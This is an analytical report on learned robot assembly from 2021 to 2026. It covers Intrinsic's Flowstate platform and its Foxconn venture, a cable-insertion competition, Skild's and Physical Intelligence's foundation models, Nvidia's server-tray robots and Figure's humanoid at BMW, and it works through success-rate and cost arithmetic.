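Intrinsic had been a separate Alphabet company for nine months when it bought Vicarious in April 2022. Before that, it spent five and a half years inside X, Alphabet's division for developing long-shot ideas, where it started at about the time of Fanuc's overnight bin-picking demonstration. Intrinsic writes software for other companies' robots and builds none itself. Its chief executive, Wendy Tan White, had earlier started Moonfruit, a service that let people make websites without running their own servers, and she hoped to make industrial robots similarly easy to use.

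### The connector claims of 2021

In *Introducing Intrinsic*, Tan White (2021) reported that the team had trained a robot in two hours to make a USB connection, a task she said would take hundreds of hours to program. Another robot used machine learning and force control to insert three types of power connector. Her other examples had more to do with coordinating several arms, with two robots assembling a simple piece of furniture and four building wooden pods for an architecture project at ETH Zurich.

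Tan White's figure of two hours for training is believable. Schoettler and colleagues trained an insertion policy from scratch in 2 hours and 20 minutes in 2020, and Stranghöner and colleagues later needed under three hours. The "hundreds of hours" figure is harder to accept, because in the Siemens and Berkeley experiments a one-line controller was enough to insert a USB plug when it had the exact socket position. A whole station, with its fixtures, feeders and safety equipment, could easily take hundreds of hours, but training the insertion would leave most of that work to do. Tan White gave no success rate or clearance, and she did not say whether the two hours included setting up the training.

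She was looking for partners in the car, electronics and health-care industries that already used robots. X's *Intrinsic* later listed Siemens, Nvidia and Comau, an Italian builder of robots and production lines, as companies testing the software.

### Buying the people behind ROS

In December 2022, Intrinsic made its second purchase of the year, the commercial arm of Open Robotics. The purchase had little to do with learning. The arm's engineers did much of the work on the core of ROS, the open-source robot framework that Fanuc later adopted. A non-profit foundation kept the ROS trademarks and websites and the Gazebo simulator. Tan White and Brian Gerkey, the head of Open Robotics, explained the deal to Ackerman (2022) in *Brian Gerkey and Wendy Tan White on Intrinsic, Open Robotics, and ROS*, but Tan White would not disclose the price.

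Gerkey said his small team could no longer support everyone who used ROS. Customers paid the team to get their own applications working quickly and rarely to improve the shared core, so it fit those improvements around its other work. Tan White compared the plan to Red Hat, which built a business on a hardened version of the free operating system Linux. She said Intrinsic had an opening because established robot suppliers had no interest in that model and start-ups were struggling to break into traditional industries.

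Intrinsic also cut jobs in 2023. Its blog has no post about the cuts, and without knowing which teams lost people, it is hard to tell whether the cuts hurt its work on learned insertion. In May 2023 it opened a private trial of its first product, Flowstate, to people who build robot stations for a living.

### How Flowstate works

Flowstate is a web-based programming environment with a built-in simulator. The developer builds a virtual copy of the station, tries the program there and runs it on the real robot. The program consists of skills, which are reusable blocks for actions such as finding a part or moving to a position. Developers can write in Python or C++, or arrange the robot's behaviour with a low-code tool.

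Intrinsic says skills can be "manually-developed or AI-enabled", whereas Micropsi used "skill" only for trained policies. A customer could therefore build a complete assembly station in Flowstate without learned motion, or without any learning at all. Not every Flowstate station can be assumed to use learned manipulation.

Most of the learning is in the vision. A vision model takes camera images and estimates a part's pose, meaning its position in three dimensions and its rotation about three axes. The robot needs the pose relative to its own base, so the software combines two measurements:

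T(base → port) = T(base → camera) × T(camera → port)

Each T is a table of numbers that describes a shift and a rotation. The first comes from calibrating the camera and the second from the vision model. An error in either carries through to the robot's target. If the calibration has the camera's angle wrong by 0.1 degrees and the port is 300 mm away, the robot will aim about 0.5 mm to one side, even if the vision model makes no mistake. That is more than the 0.2 to 0.4 mm clearance of an industrial connector.

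A motion planner computes a collision-free path to the target, normally from the geometry of the robot and its surroundings, without training. Intrinsic and Google DeepMind have used machine learning to coordinate several robots in a shared space, but this does not help a robot insert a plug into a socket.

Force control deals with the last half millimetre. In one common form, the arm behaves like a spring and gives way when something pushes it sideways:

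Δx = F / k

F is the sideways force, k is a stiffness the engineer chooses, and Δx is how far the arm yields. With k at 10 newtons per millimetre, a push of 5 newtons moves the plug 0.5 mm, enough to correct the camera's error. The push comes from the plug catching the bevelled edge of the opening. If the plug lands flat on the rim instead, there is almost no sideways force, and the robot has to search for the opening using a programmed or learned pattern.

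### One connector through the system

Suppose a factory wants a robot to plug a network module into a card inside a server. With Intrinsic's tools, the job would run roughly like this:

| Step | What does the work | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Build and test the program | An engineer arranges skills in Flowstate and tries them in simulation | No |
| Align the camera | An automated calibration routine | No |
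| Find the module and the port | A vision model estimates both poses | Yes |
| Choose a grip | A grasp planner fits the gripper to the part's pose | Sometimes |
| Carry the module to the port | A motion planner computes the path | Usually not |
| Insert it | Force control, a trained policy or both | Depends on the skill |
| Check the connection | A camera, a force reading or an electrical test | Depends on the check |

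Gripping is sometimes learned, since Intrinsic has demonstrated a model, trained on synthetic data, that generates the grasping code for a particular gripper and object. The 2021 demonstrations were about insertion, the step where a trained policy is most likely to control the robot's motion. A station that used ordinary force control for insertion would still deserve to be called AI-enabled because of its vision.

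### Machine tending, picking and the missing production customers

After Flowstate came out, many of Intrinsic's announcements were about machine tools. The table draws on Intrinsic's report from the June 2026 Automate trade fair and the dated list of announcements on the company's blog.

| Partner | First announced | Work | Furthest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comau | 2023 | Testing Flowstate | Trial |
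| KEBA, a maker of industrial controls | 2023 | Connecting its controls to Intrinsic's software | Trade-fair demonstration |
| Trumpf, a machine-tool maker | 2024 | Robots for machine-tool workshops | Joint work |
| Trinity, an integrator | 2025 | Machine tending | Adding the software to its next products |
| Foxconn | 2025 | Electronics assembly and inspection first | Pilot planned for late 2026 |
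| Fanuc | 2026 | Making its robots work with Flowstate | Trade-fair demonstration |
| MartinSystems, an integrator | 2026 | Machine tending | Adding the software to its next products |

Machine tending suits a platform much better than assembly does. Intrinsic says more than 40,000 computer-controlled machine tools are installed in the United States each year, and an integrator can sell nearly the same station many times. Intrinsic writes that these robots will "grasp and insert parts", but they will insert each part into the machine's clamp for cutting and then remove it, without joining it to another part.

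Picking has also received more attention than its role in assembly would suggest. In 2025 Intrinsic helped run a public bin-picking contest and tested entries on a real robot. Intrinsic's *Accelerating advances in AI-driven perception to unlock new value for industry* explains that the usual accuracy scores for vision software poorly predict whether a robot will manage the pick. OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision organisation, published final scores ranging from 0 to 14. Intrinsic then built vision models of this kind into Flowstate. They are useful for the "find the module" step in the table above, but bin-picking scores don't measure insertion.

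There is no clear public evidence of a factory that relies on Intrinsic's software for assembly, and no public count of its production stations for any task. When Intrinsic announced its move into Google in February 2026, it gave testing solar panels, assembling server trays and lifting a 1,000-pound car battery as examples of what AI-equipped robots could do, but named no plant where they did it. Customers often forbid suppliers to talk about their production lines, so some stations may well exist. But BSH let Micropsi's work become public, and Ford let Symbio's. If Intrinsic had many production stations, one would expect a similar public case after three years of Flowstate.

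### The Foxconn joint venture

The most important test of Intrinsic's assembly work is its joint venture with Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for Apple and Nvidia. The companies announced it at Foxconn's annual technology day in Taipei in November 2025. Both are investing in it, and the robots are for Foxconn's US factories, according to Gordon (2025), in *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*.

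Foxconn's statement, reproduced in I-Connect007's *Foxconn, Intrinsic Launch Joint Venture to Build AI Factory of the Future* (2025), singles out electronics assembly. A new generation of a product can force engineers to redesign much of the automation around it. Republic World (2025) quotes the aim of moving from "product-specific automation solutions" to general-purpose robots. Learning makes commercial sense here because it would save money with every new server model, while a slightly faster robot would save money only until the next redesign.

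Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes a full plan that ranges from single tasks to whole lines and the running of entire factories. The Robot Report also lists machine tending and logistics. The first phase is narrower and covers assembly and inspection with Intrinsic's tools, according to Taiwan News.

Seven months later, in June 2026, the venture was still preparing for its first trial. Intrinsic's *Unlocking the value of Physical AI for manufacturing* (2026) announced that a custom version of its new robot station would go into Foxconn's production facilities as a pilot "later this year". Neither company appears to have published a result since or confirmed that the pilot has begun. Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, noted that robots got less coverage at Foxconn's 2026 technology day than at the 2025 one, though that may reflect the choice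 of topics more than this project's progress. Foxconn also works with Skild AI and Nvidia, so learned assembly in its plants would not necessarily use Intrinsic's technology.

As far as is publicly known, the venture's first year produced a prototype and a plan for a pilot. That is not especially slow for factory automation. Fanuc took 28 months to turn a working bin-picking demonstration into a product, and bin picking is easier than assembly.

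### Into Google, and a station for the trade fair

On 25 February 2026 Intrinsic moved from Alphabet's "Other Bets", its businesses outside Google, into Google itself. Intrinsic said it would remain a distinct group and was making the move for access to Google's Gemini models, its cloud service and Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI* (2026) describes a plan to combine Google's language and vision models with Intrinsic's industrial software. The move also brought the former Vicarious teams at DeepMind and Intrinsic closer together.

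The stated reasons make sense. Robot foundation models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, and few companies can afford to train them. A stand-alone Intrinsic would have had to license such models or compete with Google's. Intrinsic may also have had too few paying customers, since a business with many would have had less need to join a larger one. The announcement gave no revenue or customer numbers.

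The station for Foxconn is a version of the Intrinsic Intelligence Cell, which Intrinsic first showed at Automate in Chicago in June 2026. The cell is a reference design that integrators can turn into their own products. It lets them swap tools and change processes quickly, and it runs on Intrinsic's operating software, IntrinsicOS. Dotson (2026) called it a prototype in *Intrinsic unveils next-gen accessible modular automated industrial AI robotic assembly*. A Fanuc arm assembled electronics in the cell at the fair, according to The Robot Report's *How Intrinsic eliminates manual robot coding* (2026). Intrinsic did not report a success rate or cycle time, or say whether a trained policy had controlled the insertions.

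### The cable competition

In October 2025, Intrinsic announced the AI for Industry Challenge, a public competition on cable handling co-organised with Open Robotics. It offered $180,000 in prizes, including $100,000 for the winner. Intrinsic's *Enabling the next-generation developer ecosystem for intelligent robotics* lists seeing, gripping and inserting cable connectors with the right amount of force among the most persistent problems in electronics manufacturing.

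*AI for Industry Challenge*, a post by the Intrinsic engineer Yadu, describes a contest task drawn from the wiring of server trays. The robot was a standard Universal Robots arm with a two-finger gripper, a force sensor and three cameras on its wrist. In the first round, entrants trained a policy in any simulator they liked, and Intrinsic scored it in Gazebo. The robot began each trial already holding one end of a cable, with the other end hanging free, and did not have to route the cable around anything. In two of the three planned trials, it had to plug a network module into a card on a board. The board's position and angle varied, as did the card's place on it. The third trial used a different fibre-optic plug to test whether the policy could handle more than one type.

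More than 5,000 people in 1,600 teams registered. By June 2026 eight teams had near-perfect scores in simulation, and 31 had advanced to the second round, in which they built a complete solution in Flowstate. The ten best then ran their solutions remotely on a real robot at Intrinsic's headquarters in California, and the top five shared the prize money, according to Intrinsic's *About the challenge*. The winners were announced in September.

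Eight near-perfect scores among 1,600 teams are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If a score is based on three insertions, a policy that works half the time will succeed at all three in one run out of eight, so a large field will include some lucky entries. For any one team, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Intrinsic reserved the right to change the number of trials, and the later rounds on Flowstate and on the real robot would have eliminated some of the lucky entries. Still, a few runs each by ten teams would total far fewer than the 3,000 insertions needed to show 99.9% reliability.

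Robotics Handbook's *Intrinsic AI Challenge* describes a solo attempt in which the difficulty was locating the port accurately with cameras. The entrant began with a hand-written program that approached the port, aligned the plug, inserted it, and backed off if the force got too high. When given the port's exact position, the program scored more than 280 points out of 300, with a best of 286. To find the port with the robot's cameras, the entrant tried simple image processing and then three kinds of neural network, and found that a network could detect a port reliably but couldn't locate it accurately enough to plug anything in.

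The entrant finally turned to imitation learning, which failed on evaluation scenes missing from the demonstrations, such as boards with several network cards. More varied demonstrations would have helped more than changing the model did. The entrant also regretted not keeping the hand-written program as a fallback for when the policy's confidence was low.

As in the 2019 connector study, a hand-written program did well once it had the socket's exact position. This suggests that better vision might help this kind of assembly more than learned motion, which would favour Intrinsic, whose most developed technology is vision. However, contact in a simulator is cleaner than contact with a real connector, and the experience of one person, whom at least eight teams far outperformed, is limited evidence.

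### Open software from September 2026

On 22 September 2026, the day it congratulated the winners, Intrinsic released part of its platform as free software called Intrinsic Core. The Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use the code in products they sell. Intrinsic Core includes real-time robot control, pose estimation, motion and grasp planning, simulation, camera calibration, and drivers that connect common robots, grippers and cameras to ROS (Smith, 2026, *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic*). Intrinsic published a complete example application for machine tending with it.

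With these parts, a developer could do nearly every step in the server-card example, but not a learned insertion. The control software can change the robot's path mid-movement in response to its sensors, so force-guided insertion should be possible, but none of the listed components is a trained insertion policy. The pose estimation is based on Nvidia's FoundationPose (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*). Flowstate and Intrinsic's own vision model are not on the list. The company seems to be giving away the parts that every robot developer has to build and keeping the programming environment and its best AI to sell.

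### Whether the change of plan was a retreat

In 2021, the most striking evidence Intrinsic presented was robots that had learned to insert connectors. By 2023 its product was a platform on which others could build robot skills, and by late 2026 part of that platform was free.

Intrinsic says its goal never changed, and the record partly supports this. In the 2021 launch post, Tan White already promised software tools for developers and compared them to website builders. The Red Hat comparison followed in 2022. More recently, Intrinsic has compared itself to Android, because developers can write one application for many makes of robot and leave the "plumbing" to the platform. Gerkey, now its chief technology officer, points to the size of the untouched market. The Neuron's *Google's Secret Robotics Play That Nobody's Talking About* (2026), an interview with him, reports that 80% of American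 manufacturing plants have no automation at all.

The approach also addresses the cost of engineering each site, which did the most to push earlier start-ups out of assembly. Vicarious paid that cost itself and earned it back slowly through rental fees. Under Intrinsic's plan, integrators such as Trinity do the work at each site and charge for it, while Intrinsic improves software that all of them share.

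Intrinsic does seem to have retreated from learned assembly in particular. In 2021 it gave the impression that learned connector insertion was nearly ready for use outside the laboratory. Four years later it was offering $180,000 in a public competition to get a robot to plug in a cable, and the application it chose to publish in full was machine tending. If Intrinsic had a dependable insertion skill, it would presumably have promoted that first. The competition could also be seen more favorably, as a cheap way to recruit developers and try out the platform, and Intrinsic was pleased that only 14% of the entrants worked in robotics.

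The platform could still succeed, but robot makers have less reason to adopt it than phone makers had to adopt Android. Phone makers needed an operating system, whereas robot makers already have their own controllers and make money from them. Fanuc's decision to connect its robots to Flowstate in May 2026 is the best sign so far that robot makers' resistance is weakening. Difficult programming is also probably not the main reason 80% of plants lack automation, since quick retraining did little to sell Rethink's robots.

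## 2024 to 2026: robot foundation models reach assembly lines

Intrinsic builds tools for people who program robots. Since about 2024, newer companies have tried to remove most of the programming. Skild AI, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia each adapt one robot foundation model to many jobs, whereas Micropsi's customers had to train a separate skill for each task. Covariant's customers shared one model, but used it mainly for picking.

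The new approach is partly an answer to the cost of engineering each site, which hurt the earlier start-ups. Suppose each assembly station costs E for fixtures, grippers and safety work, plus T to train a policy from scratch. A company with a foundation model pays P once for pretraining, and then E plus a smaller training cost t at each station. For N stations, the totals are:

Separate policies: N(E + T)

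Foundation model: P + N(E + t)

The foundation model is cheaper once the number of stations, N, is larger than P/(T − t), the cost of the model divided by the training cost it saves per station. E cancels out, so a better model doesn't reduce the cost of fixtures unless it makes some of them unnecessary. P is very large. Skild has raised more than $2 billion, according to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026). If it spent all of that on its model and saved $100,000 of training per station, it would need 20,000 stations to break even. The $100,000 is only an illustration, but the calculation helps explain why these companies look for customers in every industry and don't specialise in assembly.

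### Changing the model or changing the prompt

A foundation model is a policy with an extra input, a prompt that describes the job:

a = π_θ(o, c)

Here o is what the robot senses, c is the prompt, a is the next movement, and θ is the set of numbers inside the network. In the simplest kind of pretraining, the developer has a large collection of recorded moments, each with a movement a* that worked, and adjusts θ to reduce the average of

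‖π_θ(o, c) − a*‖²

over all the tasks at once. Averaging causes trouble when there are two good routes past an obstacle, as Micropsi warned its customers, so many recent models learn a range of plausible movements and choose one.

After pretraining, a company can adapt the model to a new job by recording demonstrations and adjusting θ further, as Physical Intelligence's customers do. It can also adjust θ through reinforcement learning. With Skild's newest model, the operator can instead leave θ fixed and change only c.

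Nvidia's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) describes how the company MicroAGI used reinforcement learning to train GR00T 2, the latest version of Nvidia's model, to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm. MicroAGI trained the policy in simulation and used AI agents to create the simulated scenes and match them to reality. Schoettler and colleagues had found in 2020 that designing simulated tasks took up much of the engineering time that learning was supposed to save, so automating that work could save a lot of time. Nvidia did not report a success rate, and swapping cables, while close to assembly, is more like maintenance than building a product.

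### How Skild's S1 gets from data to movement

Skild, which is based in Pittsburgh, writes software and makes no robots. Nvidia, an investor in Skild, has described how Skild trained its S1 model and how customers use it. The training data comes from four sources, and each has a weakness for assembly:

- Simulation provides cheap practice, but simulated contact differs from real contact.
- Videos of people cover a huge range of tasks, but they don't record how hard the person pushed or what commands a robot would need.
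- Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, records the right commands, but someone has to perform every example.
- Customers' robots supply data from real workplaces, but only if the customer agrees.

Skild uses other Nvidia models to add variety to the data and to turn videos into structured descriptions. It then improves the model with reinforcement learning in Nvidia's simulator, which can run thousands of robots at once. A thousand simulated robots get as much practice in an hour as one real robot would get in six weeks of continuous work. Fanuc applied the same idea in 2015 by having eight real robots share their data. For assembly, the value of simulated practice depends on how accurate the simulated forces are, and Skild and Nvidia are still developing software to model more accurately how robots touch and grip solid objects.

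An operator teaches S1 a new task by recording a video of it and using the video as the prompt. The model infers the goal, the objects and the order of the steps from the video, then converts them into movements for whichever robot it is controlling. In one test, a robot was potting a plant by itself 11 minutes after Skild's team recorded a demonstration.

Skild estimates that one short video is as useful as about 380 hands-on training examples, which a person would need 50 to 100 hours to collect. That is 8 to 16 minutes per example, which is reasonable for S1 because its tasks last up to ten minutes. Most assembly steps are much shorter. The Siemens team's demonstrations at Erlangen averaged about 14 seconds, so 380 would take an hour and a half. A video prompt therefore saves much less time on a single insertion than on a long task. The video also does not show how hard to push, so S1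 must have learned suitable forces beforehand.

S1 continually updates the robot's movements using new sensor readings, so the robot can adjust if someone moves an object. Skild uses Nvidia software to speed up the calculations so that the robot responds quickly.

### Ten steps at 66%

Skild tested S1 on unfamiliar tasks with several steps each. The robot succeeded at about 66% of the steps. A similar AI system, which Nvidia does not name, succeeded at 9%. If a task has ten steps, and each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of completing all ten at 66% is

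0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. At 9% per step, it is about one in 29 billion.

The 1.6% figure is a poor estimate of how a tuned assembly line would perform, partly because the steps may not be independent. If S1 completed every step in 66% of runs and failed every step in the rest, it would average 66% per step and also finish 66% of the tasks.

S1 can also recover from errors. If the robot notices each failure and can try again with the same 66% chance, its success rate at one step after r attempts is 1 − 0.34ʳ. A few retries make a big difference:

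| Attempts allowed per step | Success rate per step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 29% |
| 3 | 96% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96% |

These figures are optimistic because retrying won't fix a stripped screw, and every retry adds to the cycle time. Skild's 66% may already include steps where the robot failed and then recovered.

Training matters even more, because S1 had no training on the tasks in this test, while a factory would normally train the model on its own parts before relying on it. Even a few demonstrations can help. Nvidia reported that GR00T 2's average success rate across 50 tasks was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which is a much easier standard than a high average success rate.

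So the 66% mostly measures how quickly S1 can start on an unfamiliar job. A quick start is useful to a factory that changes products often, but in a ten-step assembly each step must still succeed about 99.9% of the time to complete 99% of units. Nvidia's examples of S1's tasks are potting plants, making pancakes, brewing coffee and "kit assembly", which may mean collecting parts into a kit rather than joining them.

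### Skild on Foxconn's server lines

AI servers are a promising product for learned assembly because people still do much of the work. Instrumental, which sells AI software for electronics manufacturing, says Nvidia's GB300 servers are built largely by hand. A rack has more than 30 trays, each with hundreds of connectors.

Foxconn has tried for some time to automate more of this work. Nvidia described an earlier project in which Foxconn's engineers trained robots in a virtual copy of a new plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, before starting to build Blackwell servers there. According to Fortune (2025), Foxconn announced in late October 2025 that it would use robots at its new Houston plant, which makes racks of Nvidia servers. Christa reported in *Humanoid Robots are Set to Assemble Nvidia's GB300 Servers in the USA* that Foxconn's early plans for Houston included a pilot with humanoids.

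Skild's part in the project became public in March 2026. Sriram reported for Reuters that Skild's model would control robots on the Houston assembly lines (*Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*). The companies called this an early commercial deployment of general-purpose AI for robots.

Nvidia has since described the work in more detail. Skild's software controls two-armed robots, and in one "demonstrated workflow" a robot installs a busbar (a thick metal conductor that distributes power) and a limit block (a mechanical stop), then fastens 16 screws. The robot can adapt if something disturbs it partway through. All of this is assembly, and it is more ambitious than Symbio's project at Ford, which improved a step a robot was already doing.

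Nvidia writes that the three companies "are deploying" the software on the factory floor, but it does not name the plant or give a success rate, cycle time or number of robots. It is therefore unclear whether a production line relies on the software or the companies have only demonstrated it. Nvidia also has reasons to present the project favourably, since it owns a stake in Skild, supplies Skild's computing tools and sells the servers that the robots assemble.

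Skild may not have used a video prompt for this job. Nvidia calls the software at Foxconn the Skild Brain, not S1, and the plan for Houston came before S1. The robots could have had extensive training on busbars and screws, in which case the 66% figure is irrelevant to how well they work.

### Skild's revenue and its agreements with robot makers

Skild reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment. This kind of figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Skild was probably earning about $8.3 million a month and had not necessarily earned $100 million in total. Tutova reports revenue of about $30 million in under six months of 2025, equivalent to at least $60 million a year.

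Neither Skild nor Nvidia has published how much of Skild's revenue comes from assembly. Nvidia says Skild's more than 60 deployment partnerships cover uses including manufacturing, logistics, inspection, security and food preparation. If all 60 partners were paying customers, they would pay an average of about $1.7 million a year each, but a few large contracts could account for most of the revenue.

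Skild probably earns a good deal of its revenue from development contracts or from robots outside factories. In August 2026 Tutova said that hundreds of factory robots were running Skild's software. Even 900 robots would each have to bring in more than $110,000 a year to reach $100 million. Some customers may pay that much if the price includes engineering or if each robot replaces several workers. This estimate is rough, because the robot count and the revenue figure may come from different months.

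In March Skild also agreed to work with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to build its software into their industrial robots. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Sriram that robot makers with hundreds of thousands of machines already in use offered "a path to extreme scale". He also expects a "data flywheel", in which more robots produce more data, which improves the model and so attracts more customers.

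The agreements could bring Skild closer to the number of stations it needs to pay for its model. But robots already in factories run working programs that most owners have little reason to replace. Customers can also refuse to share their data, which would slow the model's improvement. ABB's 2020 partnership with Covariant was for warehouses. This time ABB also has a financial link to the start-up through SoftBank, which helped lead Skild's $1.4 billion funding round in early 2026 and had agreed in October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.38 billion.

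### Nvidia's robots for assembling tester trays

In October 2026 Nvidia published *The Machines that Make the Machines*, an account of how it taught robots to assemble GB300 tester trays. Nvidia uses these trays to check that its computing systems work before they go to customers. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026) reports the results for the two main jobs, which Nvidia worked on with Foxconn's support:

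| Job | What the robot does | Success rate | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busbar | Grips the bar, carries it, puts it in place and fastens it at 16 points | Above 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5% in 124 seconds |
| Cables | Plugs in two large and two small connectors with their cables attached | 90–95% | 40 seconds per cable | All four cables in 72 seconds |

The busbar result is good for such a long job. Even if every failure came from one of the 16 screws, the robot would need to succeed at 99.7% of screws to complete 95% of jobs, since 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.95. The busbar result is far above S1's 66% on unfamiliar tasks, so that figure is a poor guide to a system that engineers have tuned for one job. To meet the target of 99.5%, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.97% of screws, which means cutting its failures to a tenth.

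Cable insertion is further from its target. If the success rate applies to each cable separately, the robot would plug in all four without help on only 66% to 81% of trays. Plugging them in one after another would take 160 seconds, more than twice the time allowed. Using both arms at once might save time, but ServerNews lists coordination between the arms among the remaining problems.

Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) presents the project as an improvement (Hon Hai is Foxconn's official name), but it is hard to tell how much the robots improved because ServerNews gives only the later rates. The gain could have been large if the comparison was with an earlier version of the robot, but if people had been building the trays before, 90% was probably worse than their rate.

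Nvidia's subtitle credits "robot learning, mechanical intelligence, and good old-fashioned engineering". Mechanical intelligence usually means designing grippers and fixtures so that their shape corrects small errors without a trained network. ServerNews does not report which movements came from a trained policy, so the busbar's 95% success rate applies to the whole station and can't be credited to learning alone.

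Small production runs have usually been a reason not to automate. Tester trays change quickly and Nvidia needs relatively few of them, so a fixed assembly line would not be worth building. If the robots pay for themselves, Nvidia and Foxconn will have used learning to automate work that conventional robots could not do economically.

Robot foundation models have not yet reached assembly lines. According to ServerNews, Nvidia does not consider the technology ready for large-scale use. Both jobs were slower than their targets, and the busbar job also missed its reliability target. The trays are test equipment, not products for sale. The project is best described as a pilot because there is no sign that Nvidia's or Foxconn's server output depends on it.

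### Whether these robots used Skild's software

Skild's demonstrated workflow and the tester-tray project both involve Nvidia, Foxconn, Blackwell-generation servers, a busbar and 16 screws. The two are probably related in some way, and Skild's robot may well have been working on the same tray.

Even so, the published evidence does not show whether Skild's software produced the 95% result. ServerNews does not mention Skild, and Nvidia's subtitle describes the project as its own work ("how we taught robots"). Nvidia's description of Skild's workflow also differs slightly from ServerNews's account, as it includes a limit block that ServerNews leaves out and omits the four cables that ServerNews covers.

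Models other than Skild's could have produced the tester-tray figures. Nvidia reported in November that Foxconn was applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing. According to Nvidia, Foxconn also uses Nvidia's tools on wheeled humanoids for tasks that include force-controlled screw fastening. Foxconn also has a joint venture with Intrinsic. Nvidia's engineers could equally have trained small policies for these two jobs alone. The figures are therefore evidence of what robots can do with server parts in 2026, but they can't be treated as a measurement of Skild's model.

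### A server designed for easier assembly

On 30 October 2026, Nvidia's Dion Harris said at Foxconn's technology day that Foxconn had fully automated the assembly of the compute tray for Vera Rubin, the generation of servers after Blackwell, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). Compute trays do go into products for sale, and more than ten Foxconn plants are helping to build Vera Rubin. If those plants are using the automated process, it is a far larger achievement than the tester trays.

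However, it may have little to do with learning. Harris credited Nvidia's decision to make the tray completely modular, and said Foxconn had built on that. Newtalk's report does not mention learned manipulation. A tray made of modules that slide into place could avoid many of the difficulties of the GB300 tester tray, especially loose cables, so conventional robots could do more of the work.

Redesigning the product to make it easier to assemble is an older alternative to making robots smarter. It works best for a company like Nvidia, which controls the design and sells in large numbers. A contract manufacturer, which builds other companies' products, has to accept the cables it receives. The two approaches can work together, because a simpler part also makes learned insertion more reliable.

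Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, had sounded more cautious in June. He described three levels of robot use in factories and said that system assembly still needed a technical breakthrough, as DIGITIMES's *劉揚偉談工廠機器人應用三層次 系統組裝待技術突破* (2026) reported. This does not necessarily contradict Harris, because putting a modular tray together is only one part of building a complete server system, and Liu may have meant the rest.

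### What Physical Intelligence's partners do with its models

Physical Intelligence made the π0.5 model that Siemens adapted for packaging at Erlangen. On 13 October 2026 it opened a test version of a service that lets other companies adapt its newer models over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The customer records demonstrations and uploads them.
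2. The customer starts the training, which runs on computers that Physical Intelligence manages.
3. The robot connects to the trained model in the cloud and receives its movements from there.
4. The customer tests the robot and uses its failures to decide what to record next.

This is much like what Micropsi offered with MIRAI, including training in the cloud. The main differences are that the model already has general skills before the customer uploads anything, and that it can run in the cloud while the robot works.

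Running the model in the cloud is risky for insertion. If a plug moves at 50 mm per second and the model takes a tenth of a second to respond, the plug travels 5 mm before the robot can react, at least ten times the clearance of an industrial connector. A force controller on the robot can make the arm give way during that delay, and the robot can slow down near the socket. But a factory would also need a plan for when the connection drops, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some partners had network problems.

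Nearly 20 companies have used the models, either in joint projects or through early access to the service. Physical Intelligence describes only a few of their tasks:

| Partner | Task | Does it join parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Scooping up material with a wheel loader and filling a dump truck | No |
| Almond | Removing rough edges from spacers | No, but the spacers go into Almond's robots |
| Not named | Handling a garment that was inside out | No |
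| Not named | Scooping a food ingredient | No |
| Not named | Handling a manufacturing part that landed in the wrong position | Unclear |

Almond comes closest to assembly. It makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants Axol to build more Axols. After four days with the service, its team had a model that could remove the rough edges from a spacer. The Siemens team spent two weeks on the factory floor, but finishing a spacer is easier than attaching it to another part.

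Physical Intelligence describes only one task as a commercial deployment: Actor's wheel loader, which worked in Utah without an operator in the cab. The loader can be off by several centimetres when it scoops gravel without causing a problem. Many of the other partners, such as CloudChef, AgRobotics and an unnamed dairy company, appear to work with food or on farms. As with Skild, a company can sell a general model well before the model is reliable enough for assembly.

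Foundry, a start-up that wants to build autonomous factories, is one of the partners with early access. It has raised $100 million, according to The Information's *Foundry Raises $100 Million for Autonomous Factories*. The article compares manufacturers adopting AI-powered robots with companies that get more from AI agents by redesigning their processes from scratch. A company that designs the whole factory could choose parts, fixtures and robots to suit each other, much as Nvidia did with its modular tray. Physical Intelligence does not describe what Foundry's robots do, and it is not yet clear whether they assemble anything.

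## 2024 to 2026: humanoid robots in car and electronics plants

Foundry wants to design whole factories around robots, whereas makers of humanoid robots leave the factory as it is and give the robot arms, hands and often legs so that it can take over a person's station. In most of the best-known trials since 2024, the humanoids only moved parts. The humanoid at Siemens' Erlangen factory, for example, carried totes. The phone and car maker Xiaomi came closest to assembly, with robots that load nuts at a fastening station.

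### Figure at BMW's Spartanburg plant

BMW Group first tested humanoid robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to find possible uses for them. The robots came from the Californian start-up Figure, which followed the test with an 11-month deployment of its second model, Figure 02. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the deployment. The robot picked sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, where conventional six-axis robots welded them.

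| Measure | Requirement or target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | Above 99% per shift | None |
| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | Zero per shift | None |
| Parts loaded | None given | More than 90,000 |
| Running time | None given | More than 1,250 hours |

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, which averages about 150 seconds per cycle over 1,250 hours. At the required 84 seconds, the same work would have taken 700 hours. The robot may have spent the difference waiting for the line or running early tests, so the totals do not show whether it kept pace.

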